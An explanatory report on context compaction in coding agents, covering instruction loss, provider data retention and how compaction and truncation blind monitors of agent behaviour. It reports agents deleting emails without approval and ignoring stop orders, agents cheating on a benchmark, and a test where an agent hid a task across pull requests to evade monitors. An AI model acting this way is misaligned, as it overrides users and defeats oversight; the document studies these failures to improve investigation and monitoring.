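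By this test, 9.7% of sessions had at least one compaction. Those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions, and the top 1% had 33 or more. The two clients differed a good deal, as the table shows. Its third and fifth rows are calculated from the clients' counts.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one compaction | 4.5% | 18.4% |
| Average number in those sessions | 2.4 | 4.2 |
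| Model calls per compaction | 494 | 176 |
| Compactions that coincided with a new user message | 37.0% | 8.1% |
| Model calls that followed a new user message | 12.3% | 8.1% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the higher rate in Codex to its shorter context. The share of sessions with compactions understates how common compaction is in long tasks. Half of all sessions contained only one user request, and few of those are likely to fill a context window. The sessions with compactions are probably among the longest, so they may account for much more than 9.7% of the tool calls.

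Across both clients, 86.5% of compactions happened mid-task, between a tool result and the next model call. A size threshold would produce roughly this pattern, because most model calls follow a tool result. In Codex the match is almost exact, with new user messages preceding 8.1% of model calls and 8.1% of compactions.

In Claude Code, compactions coincided with a new user message three times as often as expected from the number of such messages. Users can start a compaction with the `/compact` command, and many may do so between tasks, but the token counts can't confirm this.

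Busch and colleagues tested an agent in which the model chooses when to compact. Claude Opus 5.5 did so three or four times in sessions of 101 to 115 user messages, always after finishing an exercise or problem. Its context never exceeded 80,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never used the compaction tool in those sessions.

The rule that Zhu and colleagues used would miss many of Opus's compactions, because a context of 60,000 tokens can't shrink by 64,000. It would also miss most pruning. Codex's input shrank at 31% of new user messages, nearly always by less than 64,000 tokens, possibly because the model's reasoning from the previous turn drops out of the context, though the paper doesn't establish the cause. The rule could also count a rewind as a compaction, because the input may shrink in the same way when a user returns to an early point in a long conversation.

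The sample covers only the research group's own work and leaves out Gemini CLI and OpenCode. The 43 developers used 23 different models with context windows of different sizes, so the single rate for each client averages over quite different conditions.

Window size greatly affects how often compaction happens. When Busch and colleagues ran a recent version of Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and the default window, the context reached 277,000 tokens without an automatic compaction. With the window set to 200,000 tokens, the same client compacted once in each session of 101 to 115 user messages, and five times in a session of 212.

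## How much information survives a compaction?

In the `auth.ts` example, a 3,000-token summary replaces about 151,000 tokens of messages, tool calls and tool results, or about 2% of the original length. How much of the information survives depends on what someone asks afterwards. One sentence is enough to record which test still fails, but a summary of that length is unlikely to include what was on line 212 of the installation log.

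Tirmazi and colleagues built a mathematical theory of compaction around such later questions. It gives the minimum size a summary needs for some kinds of question, and they used it to measure how close a real compaction service comes to that minimum.

### Two games

The theory treats compaction as a game between a compaction method and an adversary, which represents whatever the agent will need to know later. The adversary first chooses a set of items, or separate pieces of information, such as file names, error messages or instructions. The method then shrinks them to fit a size limit, called the budget. A question arrives only after that, and the method's score depends on how well the question can be answered from what was kept.

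In the Context Selection Game, the method can only keep or drop whole items, and the total size of the kept items can't exceed the budget. OpenCode's pruning works this way, with each tool result as an item.

In the Context Generation Game, the method can write any text that fits. A "condenser" turns the items into a message, and an "interpreter" answers the question from that message alone. In a coding agent, the summary request is the condenser and later model calls are the interpreter. Tirmazi and colleagues put Codex and Gemini CLI in this class and describe Claude Code and OpenCode as combining both approaches.

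Generation can do everything selection can, because copying an item is one way to write a message, and it sometimes needs much less space. Suppose a project has 1,024 files and the agent must be able to list exactly those it has read. A selection method keeps an entry for each file read. Even if each entry is only a number, it takes log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, so the full list takes 10,240 bits if the agent has read every file. A generation method can write one bit per file in a fixed order, with 1 for read and 0 for unread, so it never needs more than 1,024 bits.

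For *n* possible items, selection needs *n* log₂ *n* bits and generation needs *n*. Selection therefore needs log₂ *n* times as many bits, or about 10 times as many for a thousand items and 20 times for a million. This result covers only the question "What is the whole set?", with no errors allowed and a budget large enough for every possible set. It is still an open problem which other questions produce a gap and how large that gap can get.

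### A message to someone with an unknown question

Suppose Alice has read the whole session and can send Bob one message. Bob then receives a question that Alice hasn't seen. He can't write back, so he has to answer from the message alone. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's errors within a chosen limit.

Tirmazi and colleagues proved that this length equals the minimum budget in the Context Generation Game. In the game, Alice does the condenser's job and Bob does the interpreter's, so any compaction method can be converted into a strategy for them, and vice versa, with the same message length and the same errors.

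This means existing results about Alice and Bob also apply to coding agents. If a question requires at least 100,000 bits, no model can answer it reliably from a 14,000-bit summary. A proof that 100,000 bits are enough shows only that a suitable encoding exists, not that a language model can write or read it. The theorem also assumes that whoever chooses the question hasn't seen the summary, so it doesn't cover someone who reads the summary and then asks about what's missing.

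For some questions, compaction can't save much space. Suppose an agent records which outside packages a project uses, and after a compaction the user asks whether any of them are on a list of packages with known security flaws. The list could name any package, so the summary must identify every package in the project to guarantee a correct answer. That takes about as much space as the agent's original record.

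### How many bits it takes to remember 15,000 items

A membership question is a question about whether a particular item was in a set, such as whether a certain file was among those the agent read. A method that must recognize all *N* items in a set, but may wrongly accept a fraction ε of the items outside it, needs at least *N* log₂(1/ε) bits in the worst case. For 15,000 items and a 1% false-positive rate, that is 15,000 × log₂(100), or about 100,000 bits. This is less than seven bits per item, however long the items are.

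A Bloom filter is a compact table that comes close to this minimum. It starts as a row of bits, all set to 0. To add an item, a program runs several hash functions, which are formulas that turn the item's text into positions in the row. It then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item, the program computes the item's positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the item was never added. If all are 1, it probably was, although other items may have set the same bits by chance.

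The filter needs about 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes) here, about 1.44 times the theoretical minimum. You can check any item for membership, but you can't list the filter's contents.

### A test of Anthropic's compaction endpoint

Tirmazi and colleagues used membership questions to test the server-side compaction that Anthropic offers developers, running it with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses (about 500,000 tokens) into the conversation. In the compaction prompt, they told the model it would have to answer membership questions from its summary and asked it to use whatever representation would produce the fewest errors.

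After the compaction, they asked 200 questions, each in a separate request that contained only the compacted context. Half were about addresses from the list and half about other addresses from the same dataset. They ran the experiment three times with different samples. As a control, they asked the same questions with the full list still in the context.

| What the answers were based on | Size in bits | Error rate |
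|---|---|---|
| Full list, no compaction | 7,280,000 | 2% |
| Opus 4.8's three summaries | 13,600 to 14,800 | 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% |
| Bloom filter | 14,000 | About 32% |
| Theoretical minimum | 14,000 | About 26% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% |

With 200 questions per run, none of the three results is clearly different from guessing. The model could answer such questions in the control, where it had the list, so the compaction caused the errors.

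The summaries described the kinds of addresses on the list, such as fake PayPal pages and sites about hockey in Quebec. Those descriptions don't help to tell whether a particular address was on the list when the addresses that weren't on it come from the same dataset and look much the same.

The summaries were also short, at about 1,750 characters each, although the prompt set no length limit. Even a perfect encoding of that size would have had an error rate of about 26%. A longer summary might have done better, though a model would probably struggle to compute a Bloom filter without a program.

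The test covers one model, one prompt and an unusual task. Coding sessions rarely contain 15,000 items that matter equally, and Tirmazi and colleagues caution that other models, prompts or later versions of the endpoint may do better. But the model was told in advance what kind of question to expect, and a coding agent's model normally isn't told what kind of question an investigator will ask.

### What an investigator can learn from a summary

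Remembering which files an agent read is usually a much smaller problem. A list of 200 file paths at 40 characters each comes to 8,000 characters, or about 2,000 tokens. It would fit in the 3,000-token summary from the `auth.ts` example but would take up two-thirds of it. There is little reason for the model to include it, because the next step of the task seldom depends on a complete list of files read.

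The summarization prompt also influences what the model keeps. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments with OpenCode, includes a prompt that covers what was done, which files are being modified, what comes next, and which user requests and constraints should persist. The prompt doesn't mention files the agent only read. If an agent opened a file of customer records and changed nothing, a summary could follow the prompt fully and still leave out the file.

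A missing file name is therefore very weak evidence that the agent didn't read the file. A file name that does appear is better evidence that it did, but a model wrote the summary, and its details can be wrong. In the web-address test, one summary described its list as having more than 8,000 entries and another as having "tens of thousands", although both lists had 15,000.

### Which facts and instructions get lost

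*Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, compressed the text about 37-fold to roughly 3,000 characters, and asked about 20 of the facts. The model answered 8 correctly and said the information was gone for the other 12. Since 3,000 characters can't spell out 800 facts, or 40% of the 2,000, some correct answers presumably came from patterns in the data or from the model's own knowledge of the drugs.

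The model gave no false answers about missing facts, which is encouraging, but 20 questions are too few to rule out occasional ones. The model in the membership test could only answer yes or no, so it couldn't decline to answer.

These losses do less harm to the task when the agent can find the information again. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) used search, coding and office tasks that an agent reliably solved before compaction. After models compacted the working context to 10% of its length, the success rate averaged 56.7%, ranging from 46.0% to 68.5% depending on which model did the compacting.

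Salle and colleagues found much less harm on long coding and research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored similarly whether compaction started at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, although the lower threshold led to many more compactions. They argue that the agents could recover most of what they needed by rereading their own files. An agent couldn't recover a rule this way if the rule existed only in the conversation.

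One of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, ProgramBench, asks an agent to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The first message contains three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, and the researchers had another model check whether each summary still stated the three rules. On average, summaries by Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 of the three, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

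In these runs, agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the loss of rules during compaction doesn't explain why they started. Instead, an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

Salle and colleagues examined 44 Claude Code sessions from real users, containing 269 instructions that still applied when a compaction happened. The summaries kept 81% of these instructions. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

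If an agent has changed something it shouldn't have, one of the first things investigators need to know is whether the user had forbidden the change. The summary is much more likely to have lost such an instruction than to have lost a description of the product.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports far heavier losses. They inserted instructions such as "show me the draft before sending" into long conversations, and on average only 17% survived compaction. In coding sessions whose instructions came from the original task descriptions, no method kept more than 28.6%.

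Several factors probably explain the difference from the 81% in the Claude Code sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models, and they counted only instructions that restrict how a task is done. More than a third of the instructions in the Claude Code sessions described features to build, and instructions of that kind survive best. The length of the history also matters. In one set of conversations, the best methods kept about 90% of the instructions when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and less as it grew to 100,000.

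Labelling an instruction as important helped only somewhat. It worked better to have a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of instructions, which the client adds after each summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions. Codex keeps recent user messages word for word, which should give some of the same protection if the instruction is recent enough to be kept.

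### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's accounts. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. It began deleting messages anyway. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes posts in which Yue explained that the same request had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox, she said, was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction."

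The event is well documented. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Yue's thread included screenshots of her ordering the agent to stop. The explanation that compaction dropped her instruction rests on her own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* presents it as her report. Yue also wrote that she had earlier deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive and might have missed some. The lost instruction can't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, because she sent those after the compaction. An investigator would need the compaction summary to confirm the cause.

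Wang and colleagues showed that such a failure can happen. They gave an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and a similar instruction, compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in all 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted messages without approval in 30 of them. The summary omitted the instruction in 28 of those 30.

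The instruction survived compaction in 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted messages in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions in which the agent deleted messages fell from 30 to 13.

In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam messages. Someone who read only the later requests would conclude that the user had asked for what the agent did.

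### Repeated compaction

The theory covers only one compaction. Because later summaries build on earlier ones, a detail that one summary omits stays lost unless it enters the conversation again. How errors grow over a series of compactions is an open mathematical problem. Codex warns users that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate, as Tirmazi and colleagues note.

The table shows what would remain after four compactions if each one lost instructions at the rates found in the 44 Claude Code sessions. Zhu and colleagues found an average of 3.7 compactions in the sessions that had any.

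| Type of instruction | Kept after one compaction | Kept after four |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | 93.8% | 77% |
| How to work | 64.1% | 17% |
| What to leave alone | 63.2% | 16% |

The actual losses may be smaller, because an instruction included in the first summary is probably more likely than average to be included in the second, and users sometimes repeat instructions.

On ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues found that the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of that rise probably comes from the mix of models. The GPT models compacted more often than Opus 4.6, so they wrote a larger share of the later summaries, and they also omitted more rules.

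GPT-5.4's scores didn't fall even in runs with 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex's fell after about eight. Good work late in a session therefore doesn't show that the summary still contains the user's original rules.

Whether a rule survives compaction also depends on where the user put it. Claude Code reloads the main project instructions file after every compaction, so the rules in it return, but it doesn't reload a rule that the user only typed into the conversation.

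## Can the provider recover what was compacted from earlier requests?

The provider can often recover compacted content, because compaction doesn't change the requests it has already received. Output that the client cut before sending isn't in any request. A late request may have the same gap in either case, so an investigator has to check the earlier ones to tell which happened.

### A session of five requests

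Suppose a Claude Code user writes, "The release build fails. Find out why and fix it, but leave the `deploy` folder alone." The client sends this in request 1, and the model returns a call to run the build. The build prints 400,000 characters and fails. In request 2, the client sends an excerpt of about 10,000 characters, half from the beginning and half from the end.

The model's next tool call reads `config.ts`, and request 3 contains the file. The call after that edits the file, and request 4 contains the edit and its result. The model then outputs a message saying the problem is fixed. The user types `/compact` and asks for another build, so request 5 starts from a summary.

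| | From request 5 alone | From all five requests |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction to leave `deploy` alone | Only if the summary includes it | Word for word |
| The two ends of the build log | At most a few details in the summary | Yes |
| The middle 390,000 characters of the log | No | No |
| `config.ts` before the edit | No, only the current version, which the client rereads from disk | Yes |
| The edit | Perhaps a description | The exact old and new passages |

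The middle of the log is missing from all five requests. If it contained the line that explains the failure, the provider can't recover that line.

If the client resends the history each time, the provider can recover everything in the right-hand column from request 4 alone. The summary request, which the client sends between requests 4 and 5, also includes the model's closing message.

The same holds for longer sessions, as long as the client removes nothing between compactions. The provider needs only the last request before each compaction and the latest request. For a session with four compactions, that is five requests, even if the client sent hundreds. With incremental sending, however, the log excerpt is only in request 2, so a provider that has lost that request can't recover the excerpt.

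The provider can recover compacted text from its own records only if it kept the earlier requests that contained it and can tell that those requests belong together. It must also have received the requests itself, and the client must not have altered the history between them.

### How long providers keep requests

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. The Responses API, which Codex uses, also stores response data for at least 30 days unless the client or the customer's contract turns storage off. These terms cover the API, so other terms may apply to people who sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT plan.

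According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Anthropic's *API and data retention* is less clear about the default as of December 2026. It describes 30 days as the standard setting, but also states that Anthropic retains no conversation content by default except for "Covered Models" (versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos), which require 30-day retention.

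Individual subscribers have different terms. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Data policies* gave a retention period of five years for Claude Code users who let the company train on their data and 30 days for those who didn't.

Compaction can make the original text expire sooner, because each request has its own deletion date. Suppose a user starts a session on March 1, compacts it on March 5 and works until March 28. On April 10, a provider that deletes requests after 30 days still has those from March 11 onward, but they contain only a summary of the conversation before March 5. Without the compaction, the request from March 28 would still contain the whole conversation.

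Few sessions last that long. The 99th percentile duration among the sessions Zhu and colleagues collected was about 206 hours, nearly nine days. The more common problem is probably that nobody starts looking until a month after the session.

### Zero retention and its exceptions

Some customers have contracts under which the provider stores less, or stores it elsewhere. The table shows what each arrangement leaves for an investigator.

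| Arrangement | What remains |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Legacy Zero Data Retention | No prompts or responses after the API has returned its answer, but Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Safety data in the customer's own storage, in sealed form |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention | No customer content in the abuse logs, except images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material |
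| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Automated safety monitoring, with storage that the customer controls |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure, closed to human reviewers unless the law requires otherwise |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation, open to human reviewers |

Under zero retention, Anthropic might therefore still know that a classifier flagged request 3, but not what the request contained. However, Anthropic may still store inputs and outputs to comply with the law or combat misuse, so it is more likely to have kept a session that a classifier flagged at the time than one whose problem was discovered later.

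Retention terms can also differ within a company, so two developers there may leave very different records. Without retention, the API rejects requests to Fable 5. An organization with zero retention that wants to use Fable or Mythos can turn on 30-day retention for one workspace and leave it off in the others.

Anthropic may hold another copy of a Claude Code session. Its Compliance API gives access to transcripts of sessions on users' machines, and Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years by default. It doesn't capture sessions under zero retention.

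Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests. If the client resends the history, the sample is more likely to include any given part of it. Suppose the provider keeps a random 5% of requests, a rate chosen only for illustration, and a test result appears in 58 requests. The chance that the provider keeps at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵⁸, or about 95%. With incremental sending, the result appears in only one request, so the chance is 5%.

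### Linking requests to one session

When a client resends the history, the provider can usually put the requests in order by comparing their text. Bolin explains that when the user changes the permissions or the working directory, Codex adds a new message instead of editing an old one, so each prompt still begins with a copy of the previous one.

With incremental sending, each request includes the ID of the response it continues, in a field called `previous_response_id`. The provider has no repeated text to compare, but it can follow these IDs back to the start of the chain.

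Compaction can break both kinds of link. In the example, requests 4 and 5 begin with the same standing instructions but then differ, and many unrelated sessions share those instructions. When a client calls OpenAI's separate compaction endpoint, OpenAI returns a shorter history without a response identifier, so the client has to start a new chain. The chain continues if OpenAI's server compacts the history while producing an ordinary response.

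The provider can link the requests before and after compaction by looking for the summary. If its own model wrote the summary, the same text appears first in a response and then in request 5. Two unrelated sessions are very unlikely to share a summary of several thousand characters. An encrypted item from OpenAI's endpoint should work just as well, because OpenAI tells clients to send it back unchanged. According to OpenAI's *Compact a response*, the compaction request can also identify the previous response, which links it to the earlier requests.

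Clients can send other identifiers, but these don't always identify a session. *OpenAI Responses API Reference*, an unofficial copy of the documentation, lists an optional field that identifies the end user. That field narrows the search to one person, who may have several sessions open. OpenAI's persistent connections also let a client label parallel conversations with names such as "planner", but the client can reuse a name for an unrelated conversation.

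Subagents are harder to link because each has its own history and may go through its own compactions. If a subagent branches off from the main conversation, its first request can include a reference to the response where the branch begins. If it starts with an empty history, the provider can search the main conversation's tool calls for the subagent's task description and the tool results for its final answer. Both searches depend on the client passing the text along unchanged.

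### Sessions spread over several companies

Different companies process requests to the same Claude model, depending on the platform. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud, the cloud company processes the data, and any requests retained for the covered models stay in its environment. Anthropic processes the data on Claude Platform on AWS, the Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry. An investigator who knows only that a team uses "Claude on AWS" can't tell which company to ask, because the team could be using either Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS.

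Bolin notes that users can point Codex at any service that implements the Responses API, so OpenAI may receive nothing from a Codex session.

Some clients let the user switch vendors during a session. Suppose the user in the example moves from Claude to another company's model after request 3. If the client resends the history as text, the new provider receives the log excerpt and the old `config.ts` in request 4. Anthropic receives nothing after request 3, so it has no record of whether the edit succeeded.

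If the switch comes after the compaction, the new provider gets the summary and only Anthropic has the original turns, so neither company can reconstruct the whole session alone.

Encrypted history also makes it harder to switch providers. Bifrost is a gateway that passes requests to different model providers. Its documentation page *Compact context* lists only OpenAI, Azure OpenAI and xAI as supporting encrypted compaction, and requests to other providers return an error. A client needs a plain-text summary to switch freely between providers. According to *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, a personal research page, Codex compacts on the server for OpenAI models and in the client for others.

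A client can also have another company's model write the summary while the main model stays the same. The main provider can still find the original turns in its earlier requests. But the summary in request 5 won't match any response from its own model, so the provider has to link the two parts of the session by other means, such as the user's account, the working directory and the time.

The company whose model wrote the summary received nearly the whole history in one request. It may have the most complete single copy of the session, even if its models did none of the coding.

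### Changes to the history between requests

Keeping just the last request before each compaction works if the client only adds text until then. This mostly fits Claude Code. Zhu and colleagues found that the model's input grew in 99.6% of its steps.

The assumption is less safe for Codex, whose input shrank at 31% of the steps that followed a user message. The input lost at most 1,024 tokens at 12% of all steps after a user message, and between about 1,000 and 64,000 at 18%. The client may have removed text more often than this, because the researchers measured only the net change. If a client deletes 2,000 tokens and adds 3,000, the input still grows.

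The deleted text is still in the requests sent before each reduction. To recover it, a provider has to keep those requests too, or at least the parts missing from the next request. The same applies to work that a user abandons by rewinding the conversation, since later requests continue from the earlier point.

Because the client writes the history, it could also add a user message approving a deletion after the deletion happened. A provider with only the last request might take that approval as genuine, but one with the earlier requests could see when the message first appeared. The provider could similarly check anything the history attributes to its model against the responses it stored.

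Comparing requests won't reveal that a hook or proxy replaced a line before the client first sent it, because every later request contains the same replacement.

### Who can read an encrypted compaction item?

Unlike the output of OpenAI's compaction endpoint, Claude Code's compaction summary is ordinary text that the user, the provider and an investigator with the local log can all read.

OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, says the compaction endpoint keeps all earlier user messages word for word and replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with a single encrypted item. In OpenAI's sample output, a user's request for a landing page is still readable, and the item after it is an encrypted string.

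If request 5 came from a client that used this endpoint, an outside reader would still see the instruction to leave `deploy` alone, but not whether the compacted history mentions the edit to `config.ts`. The local log would not help decrypt the compacted history, because the client has no key.

OpenAI's servers can use the item, so OpenAI must be able to decrypt it. An employee may not be able to read the decrypted contents, though. OpenAI describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", which may refer only to the encryption or also to the contents. Bolin writes that the item preserves "the model's latent understanding" of the conversation, but he doesn't describe its format.

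The item has fewer tokens than the text it replaces, so decrypting it wouldn't bring back the full build log excerpt or the old `config.ts`. To recover those, OpenAI would still need the earlier requests or the request to the compaction endpoint.

Encryption lets OpenAI offer compaction without storing the conversation. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes the endpoint as stateless, so the client stores the encrypted item and sends it back with each request.

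For customers with zero retention, OpenAI keeps the key to decrypt their encrypted reasoning but not their data, according to Bolin. If the same arrangement applies to compaction items, neither side can read one alone after the session, because the customer has the item and OpenAI has the key. An investigation with help from both might recover the compacted version of the history, even though OpenAI had kept none of the requests.

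### Storing only what is new

Keeping every request in full wastes a lot of storage when clients resend the history. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the models received 54.90 billion input tokens, but the providers newly processed only 2.34 billion of them, about 4.3%. The rest repeated earlier text, so the servers could reuse the computation they had stored for it.

Even the 4.3% contains many repeats. Providers discard stored computation after a while, so when a user returns from a break, the servers may have to process the whole history again. This happened almost every time after an idle hour. The researchers estimate that only 430 million tokens, about 0.8% of the input, were text the provider hadn't seen before, not counting the first request of each session.

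A provider could save most of the space by storing request 1 in full and, for each later request, recording only how much of the previous one it repeats and what it adds. To rebuild request 4, a program would start with request 1 and add the new parts of requests 2, 3 and 4.

For the whole dataset, adding about 70 million tokens from the first requests and 187 million that the models wrote to the 430 million gives a rough total of 690 million tokens. At four bytes per token, storing only the differences would take less than 3 gigabytes, compared with about 220 gigabytes for full copies of every request and response. The estimate probably leaves out some of the text that compactions insert, but that would add little.

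The saving is smaller for short sessions. In the five-request example, with 15,000 tokens of standing instructions and files of moderate size, storing only the differences might take about 30% of the space that full copies would.

When a coding agent sends only what changed since the previous request, the provider can store each piece as it arrives, along with the identifiers that link the pieces. Whether the provider receives the differences or computes them from full requests, a damaged piece affects every later request that depends on it.

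Deletion also becomes more complicated. If request 1 expires after 30 days but a request made a week later repeats its text, the provider has to keep that text for another week to rebuild the later request, which it is still entitled to keep.

### Reasons to keep less

If storage is this cheap, privacy is a much stronger reason than cost to delete old requests. Coding sessions can contain a company's unpublished source code, customer records from a test database, or a password that a failed test printed. Storing that password once instead of fifty times saves space but offers little protection, because a thief needs only one copy.

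Anthropic says it keeps only what a feature technically needs, deletes it as soon as practical, and doesn't train on retained data without express permission. A short retention period limits how much a break-in or a court order can expose. Customers handling medical records or trade secrets may have no acceptable way to use a service that keeps everything.

If a user pastes an access key into a session and then runs `/compact`, the model's input gets shorter, but the provider may keep the key for another 30 days. Replacing the key is safer than relying on compaction to remove it.

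Customer-controlled storage is a compromise between privacy and the ability to investigate. It works well when a company wants to find out why its own agent deleted a database, but less well when the provider suspects the customer of misuse, because the customer controls where the evidence is stored. Sealing the data may prevent undetected changes, but the customer might still be able to delete it.

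A provider could also keep cryptographic hashes instead of text. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. Anthropic already keeps hashes and token estimates briefly for an optional feature that compares consecutive requests, including for customers with zero retention. If a provider kept hashes of whole requests for longer, it could later check whether a customer's copy matched what the client had sent. But it couldn't recover the text from the hashes if the customer had deleted it.

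## How much do these losses distort the provider's monitoring?

How much these losses distort monitoring depends on whether the provider wants to know what the model was trying to do, what it did, or what resulted. Each question requires different evidence, and a shortened log impairs the monitoring of results most.

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to free up disk space. The model calls the project's cleanup script, which prints 400,000 characters and exits with an error. The client sends the model about 10,000 of those characters, leaving out a line in the middle of the log that shows the script deleted a folder of customer uploads. The model reads the excerpt and tells the user that the cleanup worked apart from a minor error.

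The provider's record is good evidence of intent here, because the user's message and the model's reasoning both describe a routine cleanup. It also shows that the agent ran the script, but it contains nothing about the uploads.

### If the model didn't see the text either

There is a good argument that truncation matters little for judging intent. A model decides what to do next from the text in its input and from what it learned in training. If the client cuts a line before sending the log, that line can't have influenced the decision. A monitor that reads the same input has all the session text the model had.

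Text that the model never received could even mislead the monitor. If the monitor had the full cleanup log, it might conclude that the model knew about the deleted uploads and lied to the user. The excerpt alone shows that the model had no way of knowing about them.

The argument is weaker when the model doesn't need the output. When it uploads a file or deletes a folder, it only needs to know that the command didn't fail. The provider has the full command, which usually makes the model's aim clear, but some commands just name a script. If the model wrote the script earlier in the session, the text is in an earlier tool call. If the script already existed and the model never opened it, the monitor has little evidence of what it does besides its name.

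The argument also doesn't cover how much harm a tool call does. A monitor usually has to decide whether a case is serious enough to alert someone, and the same call can delete either temporary files or customer data.

Many monitors also receive less text than the agent's model does. *StopLoss* (2026) trains a small model to predict whether an agent will fail. This monitor gets at most three recent steps, with each tool result cut to 900 characters and the whole input limited to 1,600 tokens. If the client sent a 10,000-character excerpt of a failed command, the monitor would get 9% of it. Short inputs mean frequent checks take less compute, but the agent's model may have acted on text the monitor never received.

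After a compaction, a monitor that reads only the latest request sees the same text as the model, but that text may be wrong. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed agent runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on a specific entry in the compaction summary. The agent couldn't tell which entries came from its environment and which the summarizing model had inferred.

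A monitor that has only the summary has the same problem, so it could mistake an altered task, like the one in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, for the user's own request.

### Monitors that read one request, one session or many

Compaction distorts monitoring most when the monitor reads only a single request. If it reads request 60 in the `auth.ts` example, it gets a 3,000-token summary of an afternoon's work. That summary may omit the user's ban on touching a folder, which makes a violation look harmless, or the user's approval of a deletion, which makes the deletion look like misconduct.

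A provider can avoid some of this distortion by checking each request when it arrives, so that the monitor reads every tool result at least once before compaction removes it. This also works with incremental sending, but a classifier that reads only the new text and keeps no record of earlier text can't connect a tool result from the morning with an action in the afternoon.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) includes an example transcript in which an agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and completes the theft of data at message 68. If a client compacted the conversation at message 50, a monitor reading only the latest request might find a vague sentence about email in place of the strongest evidence.

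Their benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. In others, a tool result contains a hostile instruction. They measured monitors by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful transcript as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

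Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on the split requests and 0.99 on the hostile instructions, compared with only 0.52 on the hostile instructions for monitors that judged the content of the conversation. Truncation leaves the tool calls intact, so providers can still monitor the agent's actions.

The monitors did worse when they had to raise the alarm after the agent's first harmful step but before it completed the goal. All of them did this poorly for split requests. A model simulated the tool outputs in those transcripts, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the monitors would work on truncated logs.

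Compaction does little damage to a monitor that reads the whole session, as long as the provider has kept the earlier requests and can join them. Truncation does as much damage as before, and unmatched subagent requests can still leave gaps.

Some harm only becomes visible across sessions, so to detect it the provider has to keep records and link them to one user or project. For this kind of harm, deletion after 30 days matters more than compaction. Keeping more text isn't always enough, though. Pramod and colleagues cite a test by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Monitors that were just given more history missed the task, and only one that tracked the build-up of suspicious signs caught it. Such a monitor might also need less retention, since the provider could keep its notes after deleting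 the text they describe.

The table rates each loss on the three questions. The ratings are judgments based on how each loss works, since nobody has measured all the losses.

| Loss | Intent | Actions | Outcome | Possible missed case | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program prints nothing about what it did | Small | Small | Large | A test script contacts an unknown server | A silent backup command looks like preparation for theft |
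| The client truncates a long output | Small | Small | Large | The middle of a log reports deleted records | The excerpt shows an error but not the successful retry |
| The client skips or blocks a file | Medium | Small | Medium | An edit disables a check that the rest of the file depends on | A test password looks real without the comment that explains it |
| A hook changes a command | Small | Large | Large | The command that ran deletes more than the one in the record | The hook made a risky command safe before it ran |
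| Compaction, if the monitor reads only the latest request | Medium | Large | Large | The user's prohibition is gone | The user's approval is gone |
| Compaction, if the monitor reads every request | None | None | None | None from compaction itself | None from compaction itself |

The last row assumes that the provider has every request. Pruning belongs in the same two rows as compaction, but it leaves the tool calls in place, so it interferes less with answering the question about actions.

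### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

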